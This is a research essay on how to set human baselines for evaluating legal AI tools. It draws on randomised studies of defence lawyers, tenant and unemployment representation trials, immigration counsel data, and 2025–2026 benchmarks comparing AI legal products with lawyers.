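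Roach (2014), in *Indigent Defense Counsel, Attorney Quality, and Defendant Outcomes*, also found that appointed counsel got worse results than public defenders. The data covered felony cases in large urban counties from 1990 to 2004, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Public defenders, attorney quality and trial outcomes*. Shem-Tov's objection to Iyengar's screening applies to Roach's too. Roach also found that the results of appointed counsel depend on what other work is available to lawyers. When good lawyers can earn more elsewhere, fewer of them take appointments. The quality of appointed counsel in a county, and any baseline based on it, can therefore change within a few years, even if the county keeps the same rules and fees.

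### Good and bad lawyers in the same system

Outcomes also vary among lawyers of the same type. Abrams and Yoon studied 76 public defenders in one office in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas. The office assigned felony cases to its lawyers at random. Across 11,866 cases, clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability were 14 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than clients of one at the 10th percentile. Since all these lawyers worked for the same employer in the same courts, a single error rate for "public defenders" would hide large differences in ability.

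Appointed lawyers also differ in the results they get. Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, studied misdemeanours in Travis County, Texas, where an alphabetical rota determines which private lawyer gets the next case. Moving from a lawyer at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th raised the chance of dismissal by 6 percentage points. The sample covered 180 lawyers and 20,895 charges. It excluded assault charges and defendants with probable Hispanic surnames, because their assignments might not have been random.

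In Travis County, a one-standard-deviation increase in lawyer quality raised dismissals by 7.1% for Black defendants and 3.9% for white defendants. An AI tool that performed as well as the average appointed lawyer could therefore still affect the two groups differently.

The two studies differ on which lawyers are better. In Las Vegas, a public defender with ten years' experience reduced the average length of incarceration by 17% compared with one in their first year, and the ranking of the lawyer's law school made no difference. In Travis County, the better lawyers were less experienced and less likely to have attended a top law school. Anyone who plans to test an AI tool against a few "experienced lawyers" therefore can't assume that those lawyers are better than average. It would be safer to pick lawyers at random from those who do the work.

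### How much time a defence takes

Overload is a separate matter from the type of lawyer, though people often confuse the two. A public defender office may have too many cases, and an appointed lawyer may have too few. Philadelphia's homicide unit does not seem to have been overloaded. Anderson and Heaton's figures imply that it represented about 700 of the defendants in their sample over 12 years, or roughly 58 a year for about ten lawyers.

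The *National Public Defense Workload Study* (2023) gives a standard for comparison. It used a Delphi panel, in which experts make estimates, see one another's answers and revise them until they roughly agree. The experts were experienced defence lawyers, who also had 17 earlier workload studies to draw on, according to SMU's *Constitutional Workloads*. They estimated how many hours a lawyer needs to represent someone competently:

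| Type of case | Hours per case |
|---|---|
| Possible sentence of life without parole | 286 |
| Murder | 248 |
| Sex crime | 167 |
| Mid-severity felony | 57 |
| Low-severity felony | 35 |
| High-severity misdemeanour | 22.3 |
| Low-severity misdemeanour | 13.8 |

The 2023 standard calls for 248 hours per murder case, so a lawyer who works 2,080 hours a year (40 hours a week without a holiday) could handle about eight murder cases, or 59 low-severity felonies. The Philadelphia unit's 58 cases a year would have needed about 14,400 hours by that standard, and its ten lawyers had around 20,800. The public defenders in the best-known study of the subject therefore had roughly the time the standard calls for, and their results are poor evidence about public defenders who have less.

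Many defendants get much less of a lawyer's time than the 2023 standard calls for. The older national guidelines, from 1973, allowed a lawyer 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanours a year, which works out at 13.9 hours per felony and 5.2 per misdemeanour, according to Law360's *Public Defenders Are 'Dangerously' Overworked, Report Finds*. The Daily Herald reported that Washington State's Supreme Court adopted the same felony limit in 2012. Even if all 150 cases were low-severity felonies, the 2023 standard would require 5,250 hours, the work of two and a half lawyers. The ACLU of Southern California calculated that public defenders in Los Angeles had caseloads requiring at least 4,160 hours a year. The ACLU campaigns for lower caseloads, so that figure would benefit from an independent check, but it is well within what the old guidelines permitted.

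Professor John Gross criticised the new standard on the website of the National Association for Public Defense, and Clinton, a senior public defender in Manhattan, replied that the study was long overdue. A practical objection in Washington is that there aren't enough lawyers to meet the standard. The panel was also made up of defence lawyers, who may be inclined to ask for more time. The hours are still a reasonable guide to how much time a competent professional would need, but they don't measure quality, because a lawyer with 35 hours can miss a defence that another may spot in 14.

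Having too little time probably makes lawyers worse, but there is little causal evidence on how much. *Making Gideon Count?* notes that researchers have rarely examined how public defenders' resources affect case outcomes. Simple correlations are hard to interpret, because a county that overloads its public defenders may also have harsher judges or more serious crime. Researchers have begun to look for chance variation in caseloads instead. One project, whose abstract the National Association for Public Defense posted, uses an instrumental variable to study time and outcomes in three counties. Mahler (2025), in *The Impact of Working Conditions on Productivity*, uses strict case assignment rules in two states, which gave some lawyers more work than others for reasons unrelated to their cases.

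A regulator shouldn't assume that a public defender with twice the recommended caseload makes twice as many serious errors. The lawyer might cope by neglecting the cases that matter least, or might miss something important in all of them.

### Defendants who have no lawyer

Some defendants with a right to a lawyer don't get one, because no lawyer is available. Oregon had so many defendants in this position that a federal appeals court, in *Betschart v. Oregon* (2024), upheld an order to release most jailed defendants who still had no lawyer seven days after their first court appearance. In Massachusetts, many private lawyers who take court appointments stopped accepting new cases in May 2025 in a dispute over pay. That July, the state's highest court activated an emergency procedure in the worst-affected counties. The procedure required courts to release defendants jailed for seven days without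 a lawyer, and to dismiss cases in which the defendant had no lawyer for 45 days. Judges in Boston soon dismissed more than 100 cases.

Without an AI tool, a Massachusetts defendant on day 44 would probably have the case dismissed the next day, although prosecutors could bring the charge again. Comparing the tool with no help at all would leave this out. If a court treated the tool as a substitute for a lawyer and let the case go ahead, the defendant could end up worse off than without it. The comparison would be different if the tool only helped defendants understand their situation while the court kept looking for a lawyer.

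A more common gap occurs at the bail hearing, where a judge or magistrate decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail. Roughly half of American counties provide no defence lawyer at this stage, according to *The Impact of Defense Counsel at Bail Hearings* (Anwar, Bushway and Engberg, 2023). In the paper's field experiment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, public defenders were provided at some first bail hearings but not others. Having a public defender reduced the use of money bail and detention before trial, and defendants were no more likely to miss their next hearing. New arrests for theft rose in the short term, so the benefit to defendants came with some harm to other people.

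Bail hearings are one of the few areas of criminal defence where researchers have compared having a lawyer with having none by experiment. That comparison could support a fair test of an AI tool that prepares people for these hearings, if the county really offers no other help. But evaluators can't assume, before testing it, that software advising a defendant on a phone helps as much as a lawyer who argues in person before the magistrate.

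### What money buys

The best available help is the hardest baseline to measure. No court randomly assigns famous defence lawyers to defendants, and there seems to be no estimate of their effect that is free of selection bias. Someone who can afford one may also be able to pay bail, keep a job and come to court with a supportive family, any of which could affect the sentence.

The evidence on ordinary retained counsel is mixed. Anderson and Heaton list one study in which murder defendants with appointed lawyers were more likely to get a death sentence than those with retained lawyers, and others in which the type of lawyer made little or no difference. Cohen compared lawyer types using statistical adjustments rather than random assignment, and found that appointed counsel got worse results than either public defenders or private lawyers. Such adjustments were far off in Philadelphia and San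 Francisco, so none of these estimates deserves much trust.

Agan, Freedman and Owens (2021) made a better attempt by studying private lawyers in Texas who took both kinds of case. The same lawyers tended to get better results when the client had hired them than when the court had appointed them. Mikdash and colleagues summarise the study as concluding that incentives explain more of the gap than differences in which lawyers take appointments. Comparing each lawyer's hired and appointed cases removes differences in ability between lawyers, but the clients still differ. A 1971 study from Arkansas, which Anderson and Heaton also cite, found no difference in how individual lawyers performed in the two roles.

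The cost of a well-funded defence is better documented. In federal death penalty cases from 1998 to 2004, lawyers spent a median of 2,014 hours and cost $273,901 per case. When the government could have sought the death penalty but didn't, the figures were 436 hours and $42,148. The comparable preparation fee in Philadelphia was $2,000. These federal defendants weren't necessarily rich, so the figures show what the government sometimes pays when it takes a case seriously. They don't measure how many errors the extra hours prevented.

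### From outcomes to a baseline

These studies measured convictions, dismissals and sentences. None counted lawyers' errors, so there are still no real figures to replace the 25% and 10% in the invented example. Conviction rates can't substitute for error rates, because some defendants, like some debtors, would lose with any lawyer.

If having a public defender instead of appointed counsel lowers the chance of a life sentence by 16 percentage points, the difference in representation decided whether at least 16 in every 100 defendants got life. The number could be higher if appointed counsel did better for some defendants, since those cases would partly offset the others. This minimum applies only to defendants whose lawyer depended on the rotation, and it reflects every weakness of the appointed system, including a judge's refusal to pay for an expert. It excludes mistakes that didn't affect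 the sentence and mistakes that public defenders would also have made.

Court findings that a lawyer was ineffective can't serve as an error rate, because they understate how often lawyers make mistakes. Anderson and Heaton reviewed 40 such findings against appointed lawyers in Philadelphia death penalty cases over 16 years, but these include only failures that were proven in court.

A regulator can use a difference in outcomes if the AI trial measures the same outcome. For example, a county could randomly give some of its appointed lawyers an AI research tool and compare the share of their clients who go to prison with the share among clients of lawyers without it. It would be useful to know if the tool lowered that share by about as much as San Francisco's public defenders did, although the county should still check that its clients and courts are similar to San Francisco's.

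## What a lawyer adds in civil and immigration cases

Civil cases usually involve a comparison between having a lawyer and having none, whereas criminal cases mostly involve a comparison between kinds of lawyer. AI tools look best when compared with people who have no lawyer. In the invented example, those people had a serious error rate of 60%. In a court where the rate was really 30%, a tool with a 35% rate would leave its users slightly worse off than if they had ignored it.

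Selection effects are a problem here too, since a tenant who finds a lawyer may have a stronger case or be more determined. But legal aid offices have more applicants than they can help, so some have let researchers assign the available places by lottery, which doesn't change how many people get a lawyer.

### A lottery for tenants in Manhattan

Between September 1993 and June 1994, a paralegal at Manhattan's Housing Court approached queueing tenants whose landlords had sued them for unpaid rent. Tenants who had no lawyer, qualified for legal aid and wanted help met a legal aid lawyer, who checked that they faced eviction and would benefit from representation. A research assistant handed that lawyer a numbered envelope containing a card, which assigned the tenant either to get a volunteer lawyer or to return to the same place in the queue.

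Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues (2001), in *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants*, followed 134 tenants in each group through the court's records:

| Result | Offered a lawyer | Not offered one |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant defaulted or failed to appear | 16% | 28% |
| Judgment against the tenant | 32% | 52% |
| Motions after judgment | 13% | 29% |
| Average length of case | 111 days | 82 days |

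These figures understate a lawyer's effect, because only 56% of the first group got one, while 4% of the second group found one themselves. Dividing the 20-point gap in judgments by the 52-point gap in representation, as in the Philadelphia murder study, gives an effect of about 38 points for tenants who had a lawyer because of the envelope. The paper's best-known figures put judgments at 22% for tenants with lawyers and 51% for those without, a gap of 29 points. Seron and colleagues used the instrumental-variable method, but those two percentages don't match the result of applying it to the group rates. The 20-point gap is safer to quote, since it only compares tenants by which envelope they got.

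The effect might be smaller for a typical tenant, because the legal aid lawyers had picked people they thought they could help. But it might be larger with other judges and lawyers. The three judges had a reputation for helping people without lawyers, and most of the volunteers came from corporate firms and had little or no experience of housing law. The trial also didn't cover tenants who never came to court, who probably did worst.

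Seron and colleagues asked the legal aid lawyers what had made the difference. The lawyers said they worked out how much rent the tenant really owed, negotiated time to pay it, pursued the welfare agency for missing payments, and got the rent reduced when the landlord had neglected repairs. Working out the rent owed is mostly paperwork, but the other tasks need someone to negotiate with a landlord or an agency, and sometimes to fight them in court.

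### Unemployment appeals in Boston

Law students run the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau under the supervision of experienced lawyers. Its work includes representing people at hearings where an administrative law judge decides a disputed claim for unemployment benefits afresh. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) randomly chose 78 of 207 callers to receive an offer of representation from the bureau.

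Claimants with an offer won 76% of the time and those without one won 72%, a difference that could easily be chance. After statistical adjustment, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 6-point reduction to a 9-point increase, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is quite possible. The offer clearly delayed decisions, typically by about 12 days. The state had wrongly refused benefits to roughly a third of the bureau's clients, and the delay probably made many of them wait longer for their money.

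Greiner and Pattanayak doubt that poor representation explains the result, because they had watched the students work and the bureau was well respected. They think it more likely that the bureau was reaching people who hardly needed its help. Among callers who were not offered representation, those who had brought the appeal themselves won 65% of the time, compared with 47% across Massachusetts. The judges also questioned witnesses, which is much of what a lawyer does elsewhere. The issues may have been simple enough for people to handle alone, although specialists disagree.

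### An offer of a lawyer is not a lawyer

More than 90% of the Boston claimants with an offer ended up with a representative, but so did about 39% of those without an offer, who found help elsewhere. The offer therefore changed whether a claimant had a representative for only about half the group. If having one raised a claimant's chance of winning by 18 points, the offer would have raised it by only about 9, which is within the confidence interval for the offer's effect. Greiner and Pattanayak also tried to estimate the effect of actually having a representative, but their interval, which they called useless, ran from a 14-point reduction to a 23-point increase.

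Several readers of their drafts wanted them to compare everyone who had a representative with everyone who didn't, but they refused because that would have brought back the selection effect. A claimant who is turned down by the bureau and then calls other offices until one agrees to help is probably also good at finding documents and persuading witnesses to testify. Including these "Go-Getters" in the represented group makes representation look more effective than it is. A critic replied that the students had sometimes phoned another legal aid office on the claimant's behalf, so finding help took no special effort. The comparison could still be biased, because the students may have made those calls for the people with the most sympathetic cases.

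A funder can only pay for offers of help, so it needs to know the effect of an offer, while a claimant deciding whether to accept wants to know the effect of the help itself. The same distinction applies to an AI tool, because some people will ignore it and others will use something similar instead.

### Full representation against limited help

Legal aid offices that can't represent everyone often give many people a little help instead. In *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012) tested how much full representation by a lawyer adds to that limited help. Their experiment involved tenants and former homeowners facing eviction in Massachusetts, mostly in a specialist housing court. Each had already met a legal aid lawyer or attended a class on eviction law, where those with a court case got help with their forms. One form, a request for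 information from the landlord, automatically postponed the eviction trial by two weeks.

Then 85 households, chosen by lot, got an offer of full representation. The other 99 got a referral to a "lawyer for the day", who would negotiate for them in the court hallway and in mediation but wouldn't file motions or speak for them before the judge. The first group received an average of 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time and the second an estimated 1.7. The offer made no visible difference to how many households kept their homes, which was 33% of the first group and 34% of the second. The 95% interval for the effect ran from a 9-point reduction to a 7-point increase. Savings were also similar. Compared with what landlords said they were owed, households saved 1.8 months' rent with the offer and 1.6 without it.

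A companion trial in an ordinary Massachusetts district court had a very different result. About two-thirds of tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those not offered it (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013, *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*).

### Why the trials disagree

Part of the answer is that the groups without an offer had different amounts of other help.

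| Trial | Help without the offer | Bad result without the offer | Bad result with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan tenants | Almost none | 52% had a judgment against them | 32% |
| Boston unemployment claimants | About 39% found a representative | 28% lost | 24% |
| Massachusetts housing court | A class or meeting, then a lawyer for the day | 66% lost or left their homes | 67% |
| Massachusetts district court | Limited help | About two-thirds lost or left their homes | About one-third |

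This can't explain the difference between the two Massachusetts eviction trials, since both compared full representation with less help. Chance is also an unlikely explanation because, although the housing court trial was small, an effect as large as the one in the district court lies far outside its confidence interval.

The court's own process probably affects how much a lawyer adds. In the housing court, the two sides almost always met with a Housing Specialist before a dispute reached the judge. This court employee investigated the facts, suggested terms and predicted how the judge would rule. Of 137 cases that went to court, only seven had a hearing with evidence. The lawyers also mostly negotiated. In cases that had already reached court when the household asked for help, households offered full representation filed an average of 0.18 motions before judgment, compared with 0.16 for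 the rest. The extra ten hours of a lawyer's time therefore didn't produce a more aggressive defence.

An older pair of trials supports this explanation. According to Greiner and colleagues, Stapleton and Teitelbaum (1972) randomly offered lawyers to young people accused of delinquency in two cities, which they called Zenith and Gotham. In Zenith, the offer cut findings of delinquency from 56% to 40%. In Gotham it had no discernible effect, even though, by Greiner and Pattanayak's figures, it raised representation by about 71 percentage points there, compared with 44 in Zenith. Stapleton and Teitelbaum concluded that Gotham's informal procedures let judges discourage lawyers from insisting on their clients' rights.

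But lawyers can make a large difference even when judges are helpful. They did in Manhattan, where judges were known for helping tenants who came without a lawyer. How clients were chosen may be part of the reason. In Manhattan, the paralegal looked for tenants in the queue, and a lawyer then screened their cases. The Massachusetts housing court trial relied on people who phoned for help, and its lawyers did not select cases that especially needed them. People who can find the right office, phone it and turn up for a class may be fairly good at representing themselves.

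### Cities that guarantee tenants a lawyer

The United States is unusual among wealthy democracies in having no general right to a lawyer in civil cases, according to a Princeton University (2022) article about a New York City programme for tenants. The programme offers a free lawyer in housing court to tenants with incomes up to twice the federal poverty line. The city introduced it in some ZIP codes before others, so researchers can compare places that had it with those that did not yet have it.

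The Furman Center's *Do Lawyers Matter?* (2021) describes an early comparison of this kind by Ellen and colleagues. Representation rose more in the first ten ZIP codes than elsewhere, but the evidence of an effect on evictions was weak. *The effects of legal representation on tenant outcomes in housing court*, co-written by the Princeton economist Janet Currie, used more detailed court records from 2016 to 2019. Tenants who gained lawyers were less likely to face a judgment giving the landlord possession of the home, and courts ordered them to pay less. These comparisons are weaker evidence than a lottery because the first ZIP codes may have differed from the rest in other ways, but they cover a whole city rather than one legal aid office's clients.

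They also let researchers look for effects on people who never go to court. Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections*, found that advertised rents rose by $22 to $38 a month, or roughly $260 to $460 a year, within two years of the programme's start. Legal help can delay or prevent an eviction, and landlords seem to recover some of the cost from new tenants. A lottery among 268 people could not have shown this, because it was too small to affect the city's rents.

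### Immigration courts

People facing deportation may hire a lawyer, but generally have no right to one at public expense. *A National Study of Access to Counsel in Immigration Court* (Eagly and Shafer, 2015) gives the best-known national figures, based on more than 1.2 million deportation cases decided between 2007 and 2012. Only 37% of the immigrants had a lawyer, and among those in detention the figure was 14%. Among people in similar situations, the odds of winning permission to stay were five and a half times higher with a lawyer.

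Multiplying the odds of winning by 5.5 raises the chance of winning by a smaller factor. If 10% of people without a lawyer win, their odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 5.5 gives a 38% chance of winning, which is just under four times as high. That is still a very large difference compared with those in the randomised trials.

Some of the gap must be selection. An immigration lawyer can turn away hopeless cases, and a person with a strong asylum claim has more reason to borrow money for a lawyer. Eagly and Shafer could adjust for detention, but not for how convincing a person's account of persecution was. Greiner and Pattanayak had earlier reviewed dozens of non-randomised studies of civil representation and thought almost none could be trusted, though they pointed out that an untrustworthy result isn't necessarily wrong. A gap this wide probably isn't all selection, but we can't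 tell from these data how much is.

Later data from New York avoid part of the problem. The New York Immigrant Family Unity Project gives a free lawyer to almost every detained immigrant poor enough to qualify, so its lawyers don't choose the winnable cases. The Vera Institute of Justice estimated in 2017 that 48% of the project's clients would win, compared with 4% of people without lawyers in the same court before the project began. That comparison is still biased, because the earlier group contained only people who had failed to find a lawyer, while the project's clients included some who would have found one anyway. The 48% also included forecasts for cases still open. These figures suggest that lawyers help detained immigrants a great deal, but not that lawyers make them twelve times as likely to win.

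### What lay people write when they have no lawyer

Court results can't show how well people do the individual tasks in a case. *Tighten, Cull and Focus* (2022), by Bridgette Toy-Cronin and colleagues, tested one of those tasks by asking lay people and lawyers to explain the same dispute in a mock online court. The court's design followed a working Canadian system, and the plan included mock client interviews, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Lawyers wanted to test online court experiment*. Retired judges then rated some of the claims without knowing who had written them.

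Lou and Shin report that the judges gave lay people's claims lower marks overall than lawyers' claims. Lay people were worse at reporting the legally important details, and sometimes mentioned them for no clear purpose or in a way that confused the reader. However, some lay people wrote good claims and some lawyers wrote poor ones. Lou and Shin also cite a survey of federal judges and court clerks, who complained that people without lawyers leave out important information or bury it in a long story.

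Because everyone described the same dispute, the experiment's results can't be explained by lawyers getting better cases. It is also one of the few studies that measure quality rather than results, which makes it a useful model for testing AI. But nobody in it stood to lose a home or a job, and a claim that got a low mark might still win in court, where a judge could ask for the missing detail at the hearing.

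### Help from people who aren't lawyers

The evidence is thinner on the options between having a lawyer and having no help, such as paralegals, trained advocates, self-help centres, forms and brief advice. The Manhattan trial was meant to test some of these. Its legal aid lawyers planned to sort tenants by whether they needed full representation, a paralegal or only advice, but gave up because they couldn't tell which cases could safely do without a lawyer. Proposals to give AI tools the "simple" cases and lawyers the rest could run into the same problem.

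Results from the Massachusetts housing court are weak evidence that classes and forms help. Households there filed an answer in more than 80% of the cases that went to court. They missed a hearing or otherwise defaulted in about 14%, while 28% of the Manhattan tenants without an offer defaulted. The class may have helped, but so may the court's staff, who phoned people to remind them of their obligations. There was no group without a class for comparison, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

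In the same trial, some households were referred to the free lawyer for the day. Only about 56% of those whose cases reached court used the service, even though its desk was hard to miss on the way to the courtroom.

Nonlawyers have sometimes done better than lawyers in studies comparing their work. Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson (2003), in *Contesting Professionalism*, studied legal aid work in England and Wales and found that nonlawyers generally performed to a higher standard. Specialising in the subject predicted quality better than being a lawyer did. Greiner and Pattanayak report that Kritzer saw something similar when he watched unemployment hearings in another American state. The fees were so low that few lawyers took such cases, and many of those who did seemed unfamiliar with the rules. First-year law students who volunteered there sometimes struggled to question witnesses, so lacking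 a licence was not an advantage in itself. For an AI tool that handles only evictions, an experienced housing adviser may be a harder test than a lawyer with a general practice.

### No single rate for people without lawyers

The rate of bad results without a lawyer can vary a lot even within one trial. Boston claimants without an offer lost 35% of the time when they were appealing a refusal of benefits, but 17% of the time when their employer was appealing an award. The type of dispute can also matter, because an employer who fired someone must prove it had good cause, while a worker who resigned must prove they had good cause to leave.

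How much a lawyer adds may also depend on the opponent. By one 1993 estimate, 98% of landlords in New York's Housing Court had lawyers. In the Massachusetts housing court trial, court records showed a lawyer for only 57% of landlords and other owners in cases already filed when the household asked for help. In immigration court, the opponent is the federal government.

A baseline can also become outdated when access to lawyers changes. The Manhattan tenants who went back to their place in the queue in 1993 had almost no chance of finding a lawyer, but many similar tenants in the same court can now get one free. Using the old 52% as the baseline for today's tenants would make an AI tool look far better than it should.

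A regulator therefore needs figures for the court where people will use the tool, broken down by type of case and by whether the opponent has a lawyer. They should be recent enough to reflect the free help that people there use. Even these figures will usually be loss rates rather than error rates, so someone would have to read a sample of the case files to find the mistakes.

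## Measuring AI errors on the same tasks and with the same users

Evaluators can give people and AI systems the same tasks and grade both by the same rules, instead of looking for mistakes in old court files.

Suppose a county wants to compare a chatbot with legal aid lawyers at answering tenants' questions. Both should get the same questions in the same words. The graders shouldn't know who wrote which answer, because someone who expects software to make things up will check its citations more carefully. The evaluators also need to say who the lawyers were and what time and resources they had. A lawyer who answers from memory in five minutes will probably do worse than the same lawyer with a legal database and an afternoon, but either result could be reported simply as how "lawyers" performed.

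*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, has a checklist that would work just as well for law. A developer that uses a human baseline has to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how it recruited them. It also has to describe the resources the participants could use and report any differences between the human test and the AI's. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or impractical.

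Developers often leave out details about the human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports on 101 benchmarks (standard tests) for AI systems that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and just one of those stated how much time the participants had. In law, failing to report the time limit would be a serious gap, because some defense lawyers have far less time for a case than others.

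Graders also need a rule for what counts as an error. Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest checking only "consequential" claims, those that could plausibly change what the user does, such as a deadline or advice that they don't need a lawyer. Under that rule, adding 49 true but inconsequential statements to an answer with one wrong deadline doesn't lower the tool's error rate.

An evaluation should report refusals to answer separately from correct answers and errors. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote 18 sample answers to six awkward legal questions to try out their method. The blanket refusals among them made no unsupported claims, but they also didn't tell the person how to proceed. Counting refusals as correct would make the tool that refuses most often look the safest, while counting them as errors would treat "I don't know" as being as bad as a false deadline.

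### AI against lawyers in two 2025 tests

The first systematic independent test of legal AI products against lawyers came out in February 2025, according to LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). Vals AI, an American company that tests AI systems, collected more than 500 samples of legal work from law firms and divided them into seven tasks. The human participants came from Cognia, an "alternative legal service provider" (a company that does legal work outside the traditional law firm).

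These lawyers didn't know they were taking part in a test. They received what looked like ordinary client requests, so they had no special reason to try harder than usual. Software then compared their work and the AI products' work with model answers. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) gives the scores, including these:

| Task | Lawyers | Best AI product |
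|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1% | 94.8% |
| Putting events in chronological order | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Redlining (marking changes to a contract) | 79.7% | Below the lawyers |
| Finding information in company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% |

At least one AI product also beat the lawyers at extracting data, summarising documents and analysing transcripts. However, vendors chose which tasks to enter, and only one entered the company filings task, so the 55.2% is a score for that product rather than for AI in general. Another product, Vincent AI, lost marks for refusing to answer when it lacked the data. For a person without a lawyer, that refusal would be much better than an invented answer.

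Vals AI's *VLAIR* (October 2025) tested legal research. Law firms supplied 200 questions and reference answers. Three specialised research products, ChatGPT and lawyers from an American firm answered the questions. The lawyers had done research for clients and got the same instructions as the software. They had two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI.

The grading was better than in February. Lawyers and law librarians scored anonymised answers, with at least two graders for each question. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, source quality 40%, and presentation 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The lawyers did better on four of the ten question types, and Vals thinks this was because they were better at understanding context and exercising judgment.

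The overall scores from this test are safer to quote than the average margins, which don't match them. Vals AI reports that the AI products did better on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points on the questions where they did better. If both margins were right, the AI products would have been about 21 points ahead overall (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but they were only 5 to 9 points ahead.

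Even those scores aren't error rates, so the lawyers' 69% doesn't mean they were wrong 31% of the time. They wrote shorter answers, which may have left out parts of the reference answer, and they received fewer zeros than the AI products. A tenant might reasonably prefer a helper who gives brief, correct answers to one who is usually thorough but occasionally gets everything wrong. The AI products' accuracy of 78% to 81% also covers only the questions they answered. Technical faults kept two of them from answering a total of seven questions, although a user would notice that.

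A test of contract drafting had a similar problem with style. In high-risk scenarios, specialised legal tools included explicit warnings in 83% of their drafts and general AI tools in 55%, while the lawyers included none, according to LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025). The researchers concluded that the lawyers had missed the risks. That may be right, but a lawyer asked to draft a clause might also save the warning for a conversation with the client.

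Vals also let vendors withdraw their products before publication. LexisNexis pulled out of most of the February test, saying that an upgrade had made the results out of date. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part in the October test but then didn't want its results made public. Since vendors can withdraw products that do badly, the published scores probably overstate how well legal AI products perform as a group.

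### Which lawyers took part

Vals says its baseline represents the "average lawyer", but its lawyers came from one provider in February and one law firm in October. The work came from firms that include some of the largest in the country. These lawyers represent ordinary commercial practice. Neither test used public defenders, appointed counsel or legal aid lawyers.

For legal research alone, it is reasonable to guess that a tool that beats lawyers who have two weeks and a good library would easily beat a defender who has neither. But research is a small part of a defender's job, and none of the tasks in the Vals tests involved finding a witness or persuading a frightened client to consider a plea deal.

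A county could measure overloaded defenders' errors directly. It might pick 40 defenders at random, give them old case files, and ask them to list the defences, deadlines and missing evidence. Half would get the time their real caseloads allow, and half the time the 2023 standard recommends. The AI would work from the same files, and experienced defence lawyers would grade all the lists without knowing who wrote them. The difference between the two groups of defenders would also help fill the gap in the evidence on how much overload matters.

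The result would still be an approximation. A time limit doesn't reproduce the interruptions and fatigue of a defender with 150 felony cases. A case file contains only what somebody collected, so neither the defenders nor the AI could get credit for finding a witness the original lawyer never looked for.

### Newer models without lawyers beside them

Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Many discussions of legal AI still quote this figure, including *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026). It is now mainly useful as history, because the products tested were built on much older models. It also isn't comparable with the October test, where the AI products lost about 20% of the marks for accuracy, because the questions and scoring were different.

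Current models do well on tidy legal questions. In October 2026, the three best scored just over 88% on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*. Models do worse when they have to advise a particular person. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench Leaderboard and Methodology* uses 262 questions that immigration experts wrote, each with a list of points a good answer should include. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, included 75.4% of the points on average, but only 26.3% of its answers included every point.

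Those two percentages are consistent. If an answer needed five points and a model had an independent 75.4% chance of including each one, it would include all five about 24% of the time. People can therefore quote the 75% to promote the model or the 26% to argue for banning it. Neither figure measures the rate of serious errors, since a missing point might be a filing deadline or just a useful link.

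The models' biggest weakness was recent law. Without looking anything up, they covered 64.0% of the points about established law but only 7.3% of those about rules from 2025 and 2026. The best model with web search still covered only 43.1% of the points about recent rules. A single overall score would therefore mislead someone whose case depends on a recent policy change.

Vals AI concludes, by an absolute standard, that no model is good enough for people to trust with immigration guidance. The leaderboard contains only AI models, so it can't show how many of these questions a busy immigration lawyer would answer completely, or how well immigrants would do on their own, as many have to.

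A second 2026 test covered the kinds of civil problems that legal aid offices handle. Vals and its partner NextLadder Ventures tested 23 models on 252 scenarios from six states, according to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026). The models met 78% to 87% of the experts' criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% for directing someone to a particular local service. Most offered a national directory instead, which leaves the user to work out which office covers their area.

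Vals required a model to meet 80% of the criteria to count as a dependable first contact, and the best model met 76%. The published results include no score for the people who do this work now, such as court self-help centre staff. These staff may be much better than a chatbot at naming a nearby legal aid office, but worse at explaining an unfamiliar area of law. Testing some of them on the same scenarios would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

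### Questions that a lawyer has already tidied

Benchmark questions usually present only the relevant facts, in a sensible order. Lou and Shin point out that a lawyer has already done much of the work by then. They say such tests measure legal reasoning, whereas people without lawyers also need help with "lawyering", which includes finding the facts that matter in a long and upsetting story. Toy-Cronin's drafting experiment found that lay people often struggle with that step. High scores on benchmark questions are therefore an upper bound on how well a model will serve people without lawyers.

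Lou and Shin ran a small test of what happens when questions get worse. They took 100 English multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark made from law school exams, and damaged them in several ways. They added a typing error to every second, third or fourth word. They surrounded the question with blocks of 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery. They also put two scenery sentences between each pair of sentences in the question.

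Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the models changed, so the best model for a lawyer's clean question may not be the best for a tenant typing on a phone. But the three models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, were small for their time and are now old. With only 100 questions, the margin of error on a single score is up to about ten points either way, so some of the changes in ranking could be chance. Lou and Shin describe the experiment as a primer and draw no firm conclusions.

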